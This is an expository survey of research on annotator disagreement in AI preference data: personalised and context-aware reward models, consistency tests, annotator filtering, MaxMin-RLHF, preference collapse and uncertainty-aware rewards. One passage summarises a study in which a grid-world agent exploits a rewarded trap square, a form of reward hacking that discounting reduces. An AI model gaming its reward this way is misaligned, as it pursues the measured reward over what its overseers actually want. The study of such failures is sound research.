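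Opt-ICL puts as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into a language model's prompt, and its developers found that these examples produced most of its improvement. DeMeVa, the runner-up, used only 10 examples per annotator. All of these figures, like the competition's vote shares, are for annotators the systems had already seen. Barreto and colleagues point out that Poddar and colleagues also tested VPL only on known users. On a close copy of that test, reward features scored 61.6% and VPL scored 61.5%.

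### Stating the context in words

A developer can specify what matters in a given case instead of modelling the person. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* by adding a description of the context to the prompt and training a reward model to use it.

They first had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 20,000 examples in which the better response depends on the context. In one, the user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the food industry. Neither is better without context, but the first suits a student in a nutrition class and the second suits a student entering a business competition. In a small check, people agreed with at least 95% of the labels.

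An existing reward model with 7 billion parameters chose correctly 51% of the time without the context and 87% with a one-sentence criterion. After training on these examples, it scored 98.5% with a criterion and 96.2% with a description of the user's situation. When Pitis and colleagues gave it only a general profile of the user and asked it to predict choices on many different prompts, it scored 80.3%. Predictions were therefore more accurate when the context concerned the question itself than when it described the person in general.

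The user doesn't have to supply the profile. Pitis and colleagues invented five profiles, used GPT-4 Turbo to make choices for each, and then had it reconstruct each profile from a few of those choices. Accuracy was 52.8% with no profile, 63.7% with a profile inferred from two choices, 69.6% with eight choices and 76.2% with 32. Two of the profiles described preferences that conflicted with the model's defaults. For one of these, accuracy rose from 31% without a profile to 76% with 32 choices.

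This seems to conflict with Barreto and colleagues' finding that language models did no better than chance with 10 choices, probably because the users were different. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the profiles, labelled the choices and then guessed the profiles, so it was recovering the kind of description it had produced. A user who dislikes adverbs is much harder to describe from 10 examples. Real people are probably harder to describe than the GPT-4 Turbo profiles but easier than that user.

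Results on real votes were weaker. On 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the trained model agreed with 77.2% of votes without context and 78.1% when GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two responses. Agreement rose to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the voter had chosen, but a context inferred that way reveals much of the answer. For ordinary votes, guessing what a typical user might want recovers very little of the missing information.

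Reward models can also ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues told them to prefer bad responses, which should have made them disagree with most human votes. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model still agreed with 65% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the trained one with 52%, and GPT-4 Turbo with 39%. Newer models may follow such instructions better.

A description in words has an advantage over a list of weights because the user can read and correct it. But Barreto and colleagues, in defence of learned features, point out that people can often choose between two responses without being able to say why they prefer one.

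### Objections to modelling people

Demographic groups explain only part of how people differ, so a model that predicts a person's choices from age and nationality risks stereotyping. In the LeWiDi competition, Opt-ICL's developers found that demographic information made almost no difference once the model had an annotator's past labels. However, a team called McMaster did get better predictions from nationality and ethnicity. Most of the designs avoid the risk of stereotyping by learning from choices alone. Jury learning does use groups, but a developer can use them only to choose the jurors and predict each juror's vote with a model of that individual.

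People's preferences also change with their circumstances. Someone may want a short answer at work and a long one at home, and a single code or set of weights averages the two. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment basic if it is supposed to hold under all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues argue that many, perhaps most, preference comparisons ask for judgments that aren't basic in Sen's sense. A model could infer a code from the current conversation, or combine personal weights with a stated context, but none of these experiments followed the same real people from one situation to another. Annotators also contradict themselves for no good reason, and a model of a person will learn some of those contradictions.

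Modelling each annotator can compromise privacy even with anonymous IDs, because choices on controversial topics can reveal someone's politics or religion. The profile experiment turned 32 choices into a written description of the user that predicted other choices nearly as well as the true description. Barreto and colleagues note that their method needs only anonymous IDs, and that a person's weights could be learned locally with modest computing resources.

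The last objection is that modelling each person separately can sidestep a dispute that needs one answer. Personal models would solve the problem for the college-admissions assistant, since low-income students could see information about the Pell Grant while others skipped it. They wouldn't settle whether to charge an adult son rent. A parent who favours rent would get a chatbot that recommends it, even though the son would have to pay and isn't the one asking.

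Predictions for individuals can still be combined into a collective decision. Pitis and colleagues list Borda count, average value and a selected jury as ways to do this. Average value requires everyone's scores to be on the same scale, which choices don't provide. Poddar and colleagues had this problem when VPL gave different artificial users scores of very different sizes. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that response to the others. This is a Borda count for each user, so strong preferences again count for little.

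## How can a contested question be told from error, indifference or an improvised answer?

The best single test is to ask the same person again. Someone with a settled view will usually give the same answer a few days later, while someone who slipped, saw no difference between the responses or improvised an answer often won't. The test can't reveal that two people understand the instructions differently if each answers consistently. It also doesn't help when everyone agrees, which may only mean the annotators were alike.

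Developers rarely ask annotators the same question twice, so researchers have mostly had to work out the reasons for a split vote by reading the two responses.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen pairs with diverging preferences from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and drew up ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then labelled another 50 pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the causes in the same way. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

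| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two refusals handled differently | 20% | 0% |
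| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot claims it can't do | 4% | 4% |

Disagreement over a pair could have several causes, about 1.6 on average. With samples this small, a figure of 20% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

The most common cause of disagreement is mundane, as when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift and one response had 356 words and the other 53. The table lists the chatbot's mistakes but has no row for annotators' own slips, which a reader can't see in the responses. In one example, a user asked for an algorithm from number theory and the responses named two different ones, so an annotator without the background would have struggled to say which was worse.

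Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than error. Their method shows why people might have disagreed about a pair, but not whether they would choose the same way again. Some of the disagreements about length may therefore come from people who found the two responses about equally good.

Few of the disagreements concern values. About 39% of MultiPref pairs diverge, and safety accounts for 16% of those, or roughly 6% of all pairs. The HelpSteer2 sample had no safety disagreements. The difference is partly due to the prompts, since MultiPref includes some from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. None of the ten causes covers a moral or political dispute about the answer itself, such as whether to charge an adult son rent.

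A model trained to detect disagreement on this data therefore learns mostly from disputes about length, layout and vague requests, but it can flag a different mix. Only 4% of the HelpSteer2 disagreements were over whether to comply or refuse, yet such disputes made up 21 of the 50 WildBench prompts that the HelpSteer2 classifier ranked as most divisive, probably because refusals attract the extreme ratings it is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues judged these prompts themselves, without collecting new votes, so the classifier's success on value disputes remains untested.

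### Can annotators explain their choices?

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise if clearer instructions or corrected mistakes would remove it, and signal if it comes from annotators' own beliefs and experiences. Votes alone don't show which kind a disagreement is. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers tend to reason in a circle, taking disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then using its supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is genuine.

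One way to tell is to ask people for their reasons. Gruber and colleagues describe work by Weber-Genzel and colleagues, who collected explanations along with labels and then gathered a second round of judgments on whether the labels were valid.

But people can give reasons for choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot responses and then justified their choices. On four trials per person, the justification page labelled the rejected response as the participant's choice. Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. Some praised details that appeared only in the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

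A fluent explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference, but the experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page didn't show the two responses side by side, and people may forget which of two unfamiliar texts they picked or trust the website's record of their choice.

### Asking the same person twice

Asking the same people a question again gives better evidence. Suppose a vote between A and B splits 50–50. If the question is contested, each person will repeat their own choice, but two different people will agree only half the time. If everyone is indifferent, people will agree with themselves only half the time too. In general, the rate at which people agree with themselves, minus the rate at which they agree with others, is twice the variance between people in the chance of choosing A. If the two rates are equal, the votes give no sign of lasting disagreement,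 however evenly they split.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one of them written with access to personal information about the participant. Ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a response much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

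These people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had better grounds for a preference than most annotators, but they still failed to repeat about a third of their choices.

An unstable choice can still reflect a real preference. If someone picks the response they favour 80% of the time, the chance of the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is the rate in this test. By the same calculation, the repeat rate for slight preferences fits someone who picks the response they favour about 71% of the time, and the rate for strong preferences fits about 85%. The sample is tiny, though, and guessing could also produce the 17 repeats out of 29 for slight preferences.

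Because of the low repeat rate, the researchers built their reward model only on strong preferences. They used 291 of the 673 pairs on which a participant had preferred one response. If the slight preferences were real, the discarded pairs still carried information, and leaving them out will tend to inflate the margins.

### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some annotators' answers reflect no preference at all. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion by Philip Converse, who found that many people gave essentially random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories:

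- A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds because the task requires it. They would discard these or give them less weight.
- A constructed preference is one that the annotator improvises from whatever stands out at the time. People judge a treatment differently when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% mortality rate.
- A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as an annotator misunderstanding the scale or not reading the response.
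- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully formed.

They accept that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they object that a standard noise model treats this person like someone who has no preference, or whose choice depends on which response came first.

One proposal for telling these categories apart is to check whether annotators give the same answer at a later date, under a different wording and with the responses in a different order, and to compare their answers to related questions. Versions of the first two checks have been run on existing data.

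PRISM reports 44 cases in which a participant rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive.

| Content | Cases | Non-attitude | Constructed | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
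|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings and thanks | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Matters of opinion or taste | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethics and politics | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Requested tasks, such as stories | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The table doesn't support Ghafouri and colleagues' claim that these failures are common in judgments about values. Only four of the cases involve ethics or politics, and none of those is a non-attitude. The absence of non-attitudes among them partly follows from the method, because the researchers classified answers as non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. And since they selected only inconsistent ratings, the table can't show how often people are inconsistent.

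For the check on wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of 150 mostly borderline prompts. One hundred people rated how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, an annotator's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points.

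For one pair of questions about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were almost identical (48 and 49). The individual changes cancelled out, so averaging over a large panel would have hidden them. For a pair of requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65, and more votes wouldn't remove that gap. Annotators may have been reacting to the wording, or they may have thought the requests differed in meaning, since a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

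### What filtering removes

Wrong labels affect a reward model in much the same way as real disagreement. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after reversing a random share of the labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved a small model's average margin, and reversing about 33% halved a larger model's. Accuracy is a poor warning sign, since it fell by only 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels.

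One remedy is to drop inconsistent annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues report that doing so in PluriHarms changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. The analysis in the paper's appendix supports smaller effects.

PluriHarms annotators rated each prompt once, so the researchers measured inconsistency indirectly. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or child harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance in random sets of that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the theme doesn't help predict how the annotator will rate a prompt.

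The more consistent half of annotators, those with the lower ratios, gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. The researchers also repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with draws from everyone, the verdict changed on 17 of the 150 prompts (11%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 (7%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two shares.

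The ratio may also penalise careful judgment. Suppose two annotators each have a variance of 1,000 in random sets of their ratings. One rates five prompts about child harm 85, 90, 90, 90 and 95, and gets a ratio of 0.01. The other weighs the details of each prompt, rates them 10, 30, 60, 80 and 95, and gets a ratio of 0.98. Yet the second annotator might give the same ratings next week. Someone who treats every prompt on a sensitive topic as harmful gets a low ratio, which could explain why low ratios went with high harm ratings.

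Filtering out annotators with high values of this ratio would have removed a permissive viewpoint, because those annotators were more permissive than the rest. The filter would probably not have removed a demographic group, since annotators' race, gender, age, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio.

The risk to minorities is greater when developers judge annotators by whether they agree with everyone else. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated 150 annotators, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group that held the opposite view on divisive items. As the share of divisive items rose, standard methods for estimating the correct label became worse at recovering the minority's view. On a divisive item, a conscientious minority annotator agrees with about 20% of other conscientious annotators and so looks less reliable than someone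 who clicks at random, who agrees with half of them.

Ivey and colleagues propose a method that estimates a separate label for each group and compares annotators with their own group. In simulations, its reliability estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the closest standard method. But the simulated annotators behaved exactly as the method assumes, with everyone in a group sharing one view unless they were answering carelessly. The method also requires knowing which group each annotator belongs to.

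Comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones doesn't penalise consistent dissent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. With 20 repeats, a person's measured consistency is typically off by about ten percentage points, which is too imprecise to reliably distinguish someone who answers at random from someone who gives the same answer 68% of the time.

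### One word, two meanings

Two annotators can pass every consistency test and still be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. For the user panicking about a presentation, the first might always prefer the blunt reply and the second the sympathetic one. Their votes would make the question look contested even if both agreed on which reply was more informative and which was kinder.

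To find disagreements caused by unclear criteria, researchers can interview annotators about how they understood them and check whether groups that otherwise rate similarly diverge on one item. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing abstract criteria with specific ones, such as accurate, complete and clearly written, and explaining them with examples. If a split disappears when annotators rate informativeness and kindness separately, the wording of the original criterion caused it.

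A developer who needs one verdict must still decide how to combine the separate ratings, and people may disagree about that. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving annotators explicit weights, such as putting accuracy before fluency. This makes the labels more consistent, but the instructions can also settle a dispute about values. Suppose the guidelines for the rent question told annotators to prefer advice that encourages adult children to be independent. Nearly everyone might then choose the response that advises charging the son rent. The dataset would show a consensus that came from the guidelines, so a split that disappears under clearer instructions isn't always noise.

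### When the annotators are too alike

A narrow pool can also produce agreement on a question that divides the public. Suppose the public is evenly split between answers A and B, but 90% of the people a developer hires favour A. Three annotators drawn from this pool will all agree 73% of the time. Each annotator may give the same answer again next week, so repeating the question won't reveal the problem.

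In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues measured how much annotators' backgrounds matter for judgments of harm. More educated, male and liberal annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, while those who used social media more or had more experience of online toxicity tended to give higher ones. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the researchers allowed traits to interact, compared with 27% for prompt content.

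A small shift in annotator strictness can still change verdicts on borderline prompts. In the filtering analysis, drawing only from annotators who were about 6.6 points stricter on average changed 11% of those verdicts. A developer who hired mainly strict or mainly permissive annotators could cause changes of a similar size without filtering anyone.

Wu's study allows a rough comparison between two pools. The new participants agreed with the existing labels in Anthropic's preference data only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance and below the 63% agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its annotators. The difference in participants doesn't fully explain the gap, because Wu's participants, unlike the original annotators, were judging replies to messages they hadn't written. To isolate the effect of the pool, a developer would have to give the same pairs and instructions to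 two groups recruited in different ways, and ask some people in each group twice.

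## What can a system do with a measured disagreement, and does the measure hold on new questions?

A developer who knows that people disagree about a question can steer the chatbot away from divisive answers, favour the worst-off group, offer several answers, or leave the choice to the user or a reviewer. Each option requires a judgement about whose objections count, and votes can't supply it. Researchers have tested a few of these options, mostly on benchmarks with right answers or with simulated people. All of the options need an estimate of disagreement that holds on new questions. On those questions, a model may predict agreement only because it has seen nothing similar.

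### One 60–40 question

Suppose 60 of 100 people want the chatbot to advise charging an adult son rent (response A), and 40 want it to advise against doing so (response B). A third response, C, gives considerations on both sides and recommends nothing. Everyone values the advice they favour at 10, the opposite advice at 0 and C at 4. Pairwise choices wouldn't reveal these numbers, but several of the rules in the table require them.

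| Rule | Answer to the rent question | Whose objections count |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average value | Always A (6, against 4 for B and C) | Everyone's, by strength |
| Highest 10% quantile | Always C (4, against 0 for A and B) | Those of any group larger than a tenth |
| Best for the worst-off group | A half the time, B half the time (5 for each group) | Each group's equally, whatever its size |
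| Sampling by support | A 60% of the time, B 40% | Each group's, by size |
| Several answers | A and B together | Those of any group with enough support to be listed |
| Asking the user | Whichever the user favours | The user's |
| Human review | Whichever the reviewers choose | The reviewers' |

Scoring responses by a low quantile more than halved one model's preference for unsafe responses when its labels mixed helpfulness and harmlessness. This method suits cases where a serious objection should block a response. But A would score 0 if 11 out of 100 people objected and 10 if nine did, so a small minority has either a veto or no influence, depending on where the developer sets the cutoff. On the rent question, the method makes the chatbot noncommittal because more than a tenth of people object to any clear advice.

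If 60% of people favour answer A and 40% favour B, a chatbot that samples answers in proportion to their support gives 52% of people the advice they favour (0.6² + 0.4²), compared with 60% if it always gives A. A parent who asks twice may also get opposite advice. Halpern and colleagues, whose sets of reward functions match annotators' vote shares, suggest sampling for creative work such as stories and images. For open-ended advice, they suggest showing several answers or combining them into one. The developer then has to decide how much support an answer needs to be included, and whether to include popular factual errors.

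Halpern and colleagues also suggest matching the answer to a preference the user has stated, which suits a personal assistant. Asking the user takes one extra message, though the son still has no say. Training could discourage such questions, because the AI judge that Zhang and colleagues tested gave lower scores to responses that asked what the user meant.

Human review can correct a model's mistakes, but it doesn't settle a real disagreement. If three reviewers drawn from the same population voted on the rent question, a majority would choose A 65% of the time and B the rest.

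### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the worst-off-group rule into a training method. They took it from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, which holds that society should make its worst-off members as well off as possible. The method has three steps:

1. Assign each annotator to whichever of several reward models gives their recorded choices the highest probability.
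2. Retrain each reward model on its own annotators' choices, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Throughout the chatbot's training, find the group whose reward model gives the chatbot's responses the lowest average score, and train the chatbot to raise that score.

Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on how far a chatbot trained on one pooled score falls short of the best chatbot for a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the annotators shrinks. If two groups make up 60% and 40% of the annotators, the bound is 1.5 times as high for the smaller group.

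To test the method, they had GPT-4 simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained chatbot's responses with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B, on 50 prompts. The table gives the reward model's accuracy for each group and the chatbot's win rate, judged by each group's preferences.

| Training | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
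|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the larger group outnumbered the smaller one 10 to 1, the pooled reward model predicted the smaller group's choices worse than guessing would, and the chatbot trained on it suited that group less well than the starting model did. MaxMin helped the smaller group without visibly hurting the larger one. With 50 prompts, a gap of a few points could be chance, but the smaller group also did better under MaxMin in two other pairs of groups.

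The simulated annotators came in exactly two distinct types, and the method had sorted them all correctly after four rounds. Real annotators would be harder to sort. The groups' wishes may also have been easy to combine. In a smaller test with film reviews, 80% of annotators wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A review can be both positive and short, but no response to the rent question pleases both groups.

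The rule also has to compare scores across groups to find the worst-off group, but people's choices between responses determine each group's scores only up to an added constant. If the 40 people who oppose rent had scores 5 points higher for every response, they would make the same choices, but the chatbot would treat them as better off and give A 75% of the time instead of 50%.

### Preference collapse

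Sampling by support requires a chatbot that really does give A 60% of the time, and standard training rarely produces one. The penalty for drifting from the starting model keeps the ideal chatbot from always giving the majority's answer, but it also carries over the starting model's own habits, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. For two responses, the exact solution given earlier becomes

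odds of A = (starting model's odds of A) × (odds from the vote)^(1/β)

The 60–40 vote gives odds of 1.5. The table shows how often the ideal chatbot would choose A over B.

| Starting model's share for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 10% | 14% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% |

A weak penalty (β = 0.1) amplifies the majority's view. A stronger one (β = 1) mostly preserves the starting model's behavior, so it can suppress the majority's answer as easily as the minority's. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, where the starting model almost always gives one response and the trained model still almost never gives the other. It occurs even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly.

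They found that such extremes are common. When they drew two random responses to each prompt from Llama-2-7B or the smaller OPT-1.3B, the starting model's share for one of them was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's predictions were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is the cause. A response's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so 20 extra words with a probability of 0.8 each make a response about 87 times less likely.

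Their remedy replaces the drift penalty with a term that rewards variety. The ideal chatbot then gives each response with probability proportional to e^r, regardless of the starting model, so a 60–40 vote for A leads it to give A 60% of the time. Because this would also make the chatbot produce gibberish, the practical version keeps the old penalty for responses that the starting model finds very unlikely.

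The remedy reduced the average divergence between the chatbot's choices and the reward model's predictions from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still large, equal to what we would see if the chatbot always gave a response that, by the reward model's prediction, only 21% of people would prefer. Responses on Llama-2-7B also more than doubled in length, from 108 to 254. Xiao and colleagues compared the chatbot with the reward model, not with people's votes, so the remedy would reproduce any error in the reward model's margins.

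### Penalising or rejecting uncertain responses

A developer can also lower a response's score when its predicted spread is wide. Wang and colleagues tried this with their diffusion reward model, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from each response's mean score. In the rent example, A has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4.9, so it scores 4.04 and narrowly beats C. With a penalty of 0.5 standard deviations, A would score 3.55 and lose. The winning response on a contested question can therefore depend on a constant that the developer picked for other reasons.

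The penalty improved the model's choice of the best response in every benchmark setting tested, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. Setting aside the least certain cases raised accuracy on the remaining cases by much more. Wang and colleagues measured how often the runner-up's sampled scores beat the winner's, and excluded the 30% of cases where this happened most often. Accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 points on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and by an average of 2.8 points on five tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code.

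When choosing the more helpful of two responses, the model was right 80.8% of the time overall and 88.1% on the pairs left after the rejections, which implies about 64% on the rejected pairs. The overlap therefore identifies pairs on which the model is often wrong. But these results compare the diffusion model only with itself, so an ordinary reward model might do as well by rejecting pairs with small margins. The benchmarks also record one correct answer per pair, so the results don't show that people disagree about the rejected pairs.

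Reviewing the 3,000 rejected pairs in a set of 10,000 would cost $75,000, at 25 votes per pair and a dollar per vote.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tested a discount based on annotators' disagreement:

discounted value = estimated value / (1 + λ(α × model uncertainty + β × annotator spread))

α and β are weights (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty), and λ sets the strength of the discount. With λ at 1, both weights at 0.5 and no model uncertainty, A's value in the rent example falls from 6 to 1.7, while C's stays at 4.

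The test used an agent moving around a small grid, not a chatbot. One square, the trap, gave a tempting reward but was bad by the true objective. Three simulated annotators scored the agent's moves. One was accurate, one mildly overrated the trap, and one scored it erratically. With no discount on the reward, the agent visited the trap 16.2 times on average. Discounting only for disagreement among annotators reduced this to 9 visits, discounting only for the model's uncertainty to 4, and discounting for both to about 0. Measuring both uncertainties but not discounting for them left 13.5 visits.

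Singha puts the gap between the agent's observed and true returns at 3.2, but the reported returns (9.1 and −4.0) are 13.1 apart. The main limitation is that Singha programmed the annotators to disagree about a trap that was in fact bad, so disagreement was a reliable sign of a mistake. Disagreement about rent is not a sign of a mistake, and the same discount would push the chatbot away from clear advice.

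### Does the same group always lose?

The predicted spread for a response shows that some people object to it, but not who they are. Suppose a chatbot gives the majority's answer to ten questions that each split people 60–40. If the same 40% of people are in the minority every time, they disagree with all ten answers. If the minorities form independently, only about one person in 10,000 does. The predicted spreads would be identical in both cases.

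Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) make this criticism in *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. They accept that a spread is enough for judging a single response, but argue that it fails when a system makes a series of decisions affecting the same people. Instead, they propose learning a set of complete reward functions. Their method shuffles the recorded choices and discards candidate reward functions that disagree with the first choice, then with the second, and so on, skipping any choice that no remaining candidate matches. Different shuffles favour different compatible sets of choices, so the surviving functions should include one for each group, even without records of who made each choice.

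In a small grid world where two groups preferred different doors, the method found a suitable policy for each group. On the helpful–harmless labels that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, the set scored the unsafe response higher in 17.6% of cases when Boldi and colleagues averaged its scores, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Taking the 10% quantile across the set reduced this to 15.0%, close to the 13.4% for the low quantile of a categorical spread. The set therefore had no clear advantage over a spread for single responses. Boldi and colleagues didn't test a language model on a series of decisions, where the set should help most.

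### Agreement or ignorance?

On a new question, the model estimates the spread from training examples that look similar. If the rent question resembles budgeting questions on which annotators agreed, the model may predict a narrow spread even though people are divided. A narrow predicted spread can therefore mean either that people agree or that the training data lacked relevant examples, and a low-quantile rule would treat both cases as agreement.

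An ensemble, a set of reward models trained separately on the same data, can help detect ignorance. In the version *RewardUQ* (2026) describes, several small networks score the same response using one language model's representation of the text, and the standard deviation of their scores measures the uncertainty.

The ensemble's spread measures missing data, not disagreement between people. With enough votes on the rent question, every member learns a margin of 0.41, so the spread is close to zero even though 40% of people dissent. On an unfamiliar question that everyone would answer the same way, the members may give margins as different as −1.2 and 2.1. Halpern and colleagues' reward functions, by contrast, differ because training fits them to vote shares.

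The spread can mislead even as a measure of missing data. Two members may agree on every margin while one scores every response 3 points higher, which gives each response a standard deviation of 2.1. *RewardUQ* warns that this arbitrary constant can inflate uncertainty estimates unless training controls it.

The opposite error is harder to fix. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained an ensemble of reward models that differed in the starting values of their final layer. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but the spread of its members' predictions was only weakly correlated with its errors. Using the spread to choose which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one language model, and suggested training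 several language models instead. Singha's grid-world agent, whose ensemble members didn't share a pretrained model, benefited more from the ensemble than from annotator spread. But Singha warns that ensemble members can agree on a misleading reward.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) combines the two approaches with an ensemble whose members each predict a mean and a variance. If every member predicts a wide spread and their means are close, the question is probably familiar and divisive. If their means are far apart, the model needs more data. The paper proposes discarding or penalising uncertain cases to keep the chatbot from learning undesired behaviour. Doing this for both kinds of uncertainty would remove contested questions along with unfamiliar ones, though more labels would help only with the unfamiliar ones.

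### Testing the estimate on other data

Zhang and colleagues tested each disagreement detector only against other votes from the dataset they had trained it on, because they collected no such votes for WildBench. Wang and colleagues came closer to testing transfer. They trained on a mixture of public sources and compared the predicted distributions with repeated ratings from HelpSteer2, but this is weaker evidence about new questions if those sources overlap with HelpSteer2. Neither study trained a detector on split votes from one dataset and tested it on split votes from another.

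Accuracy may well drop on new questions, because datasets differ in what divides their annotators. A model trained only on HelpSteer2, for example, would have few examples of how people disagree about safety.

A detector that stays just as accurate on new questions can also become less useful if fewer of them divide people. If Zhang and colleagues' best model for MultiPref flagged enough pairs to catch half of the diverging ones, about half of its flags would be right on that dataset, where 39% of pairs diverge. On a new set where only 10% diverge, about 14% of its flags would be right, and reviewers would spend most of their time on questions that don't divide people.

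A developer can check for this with a small sample of new votes. If a model predicts that every pair splits 60–40, two randomly chosen people should agree on 52% of pairs. Collecting two votes on each of 400 pairs would cost roughly $800 at a dollar per label and measure the actual agreement rate to within about 5 points, with 95% confidence. If people agreed on 75% of pairs, the model would be overestimating disagreement. The developer could also compare agreement on flagged and unflagged pairs. If the flags are informative, agreement should be clearly lower on the flagged pairs.
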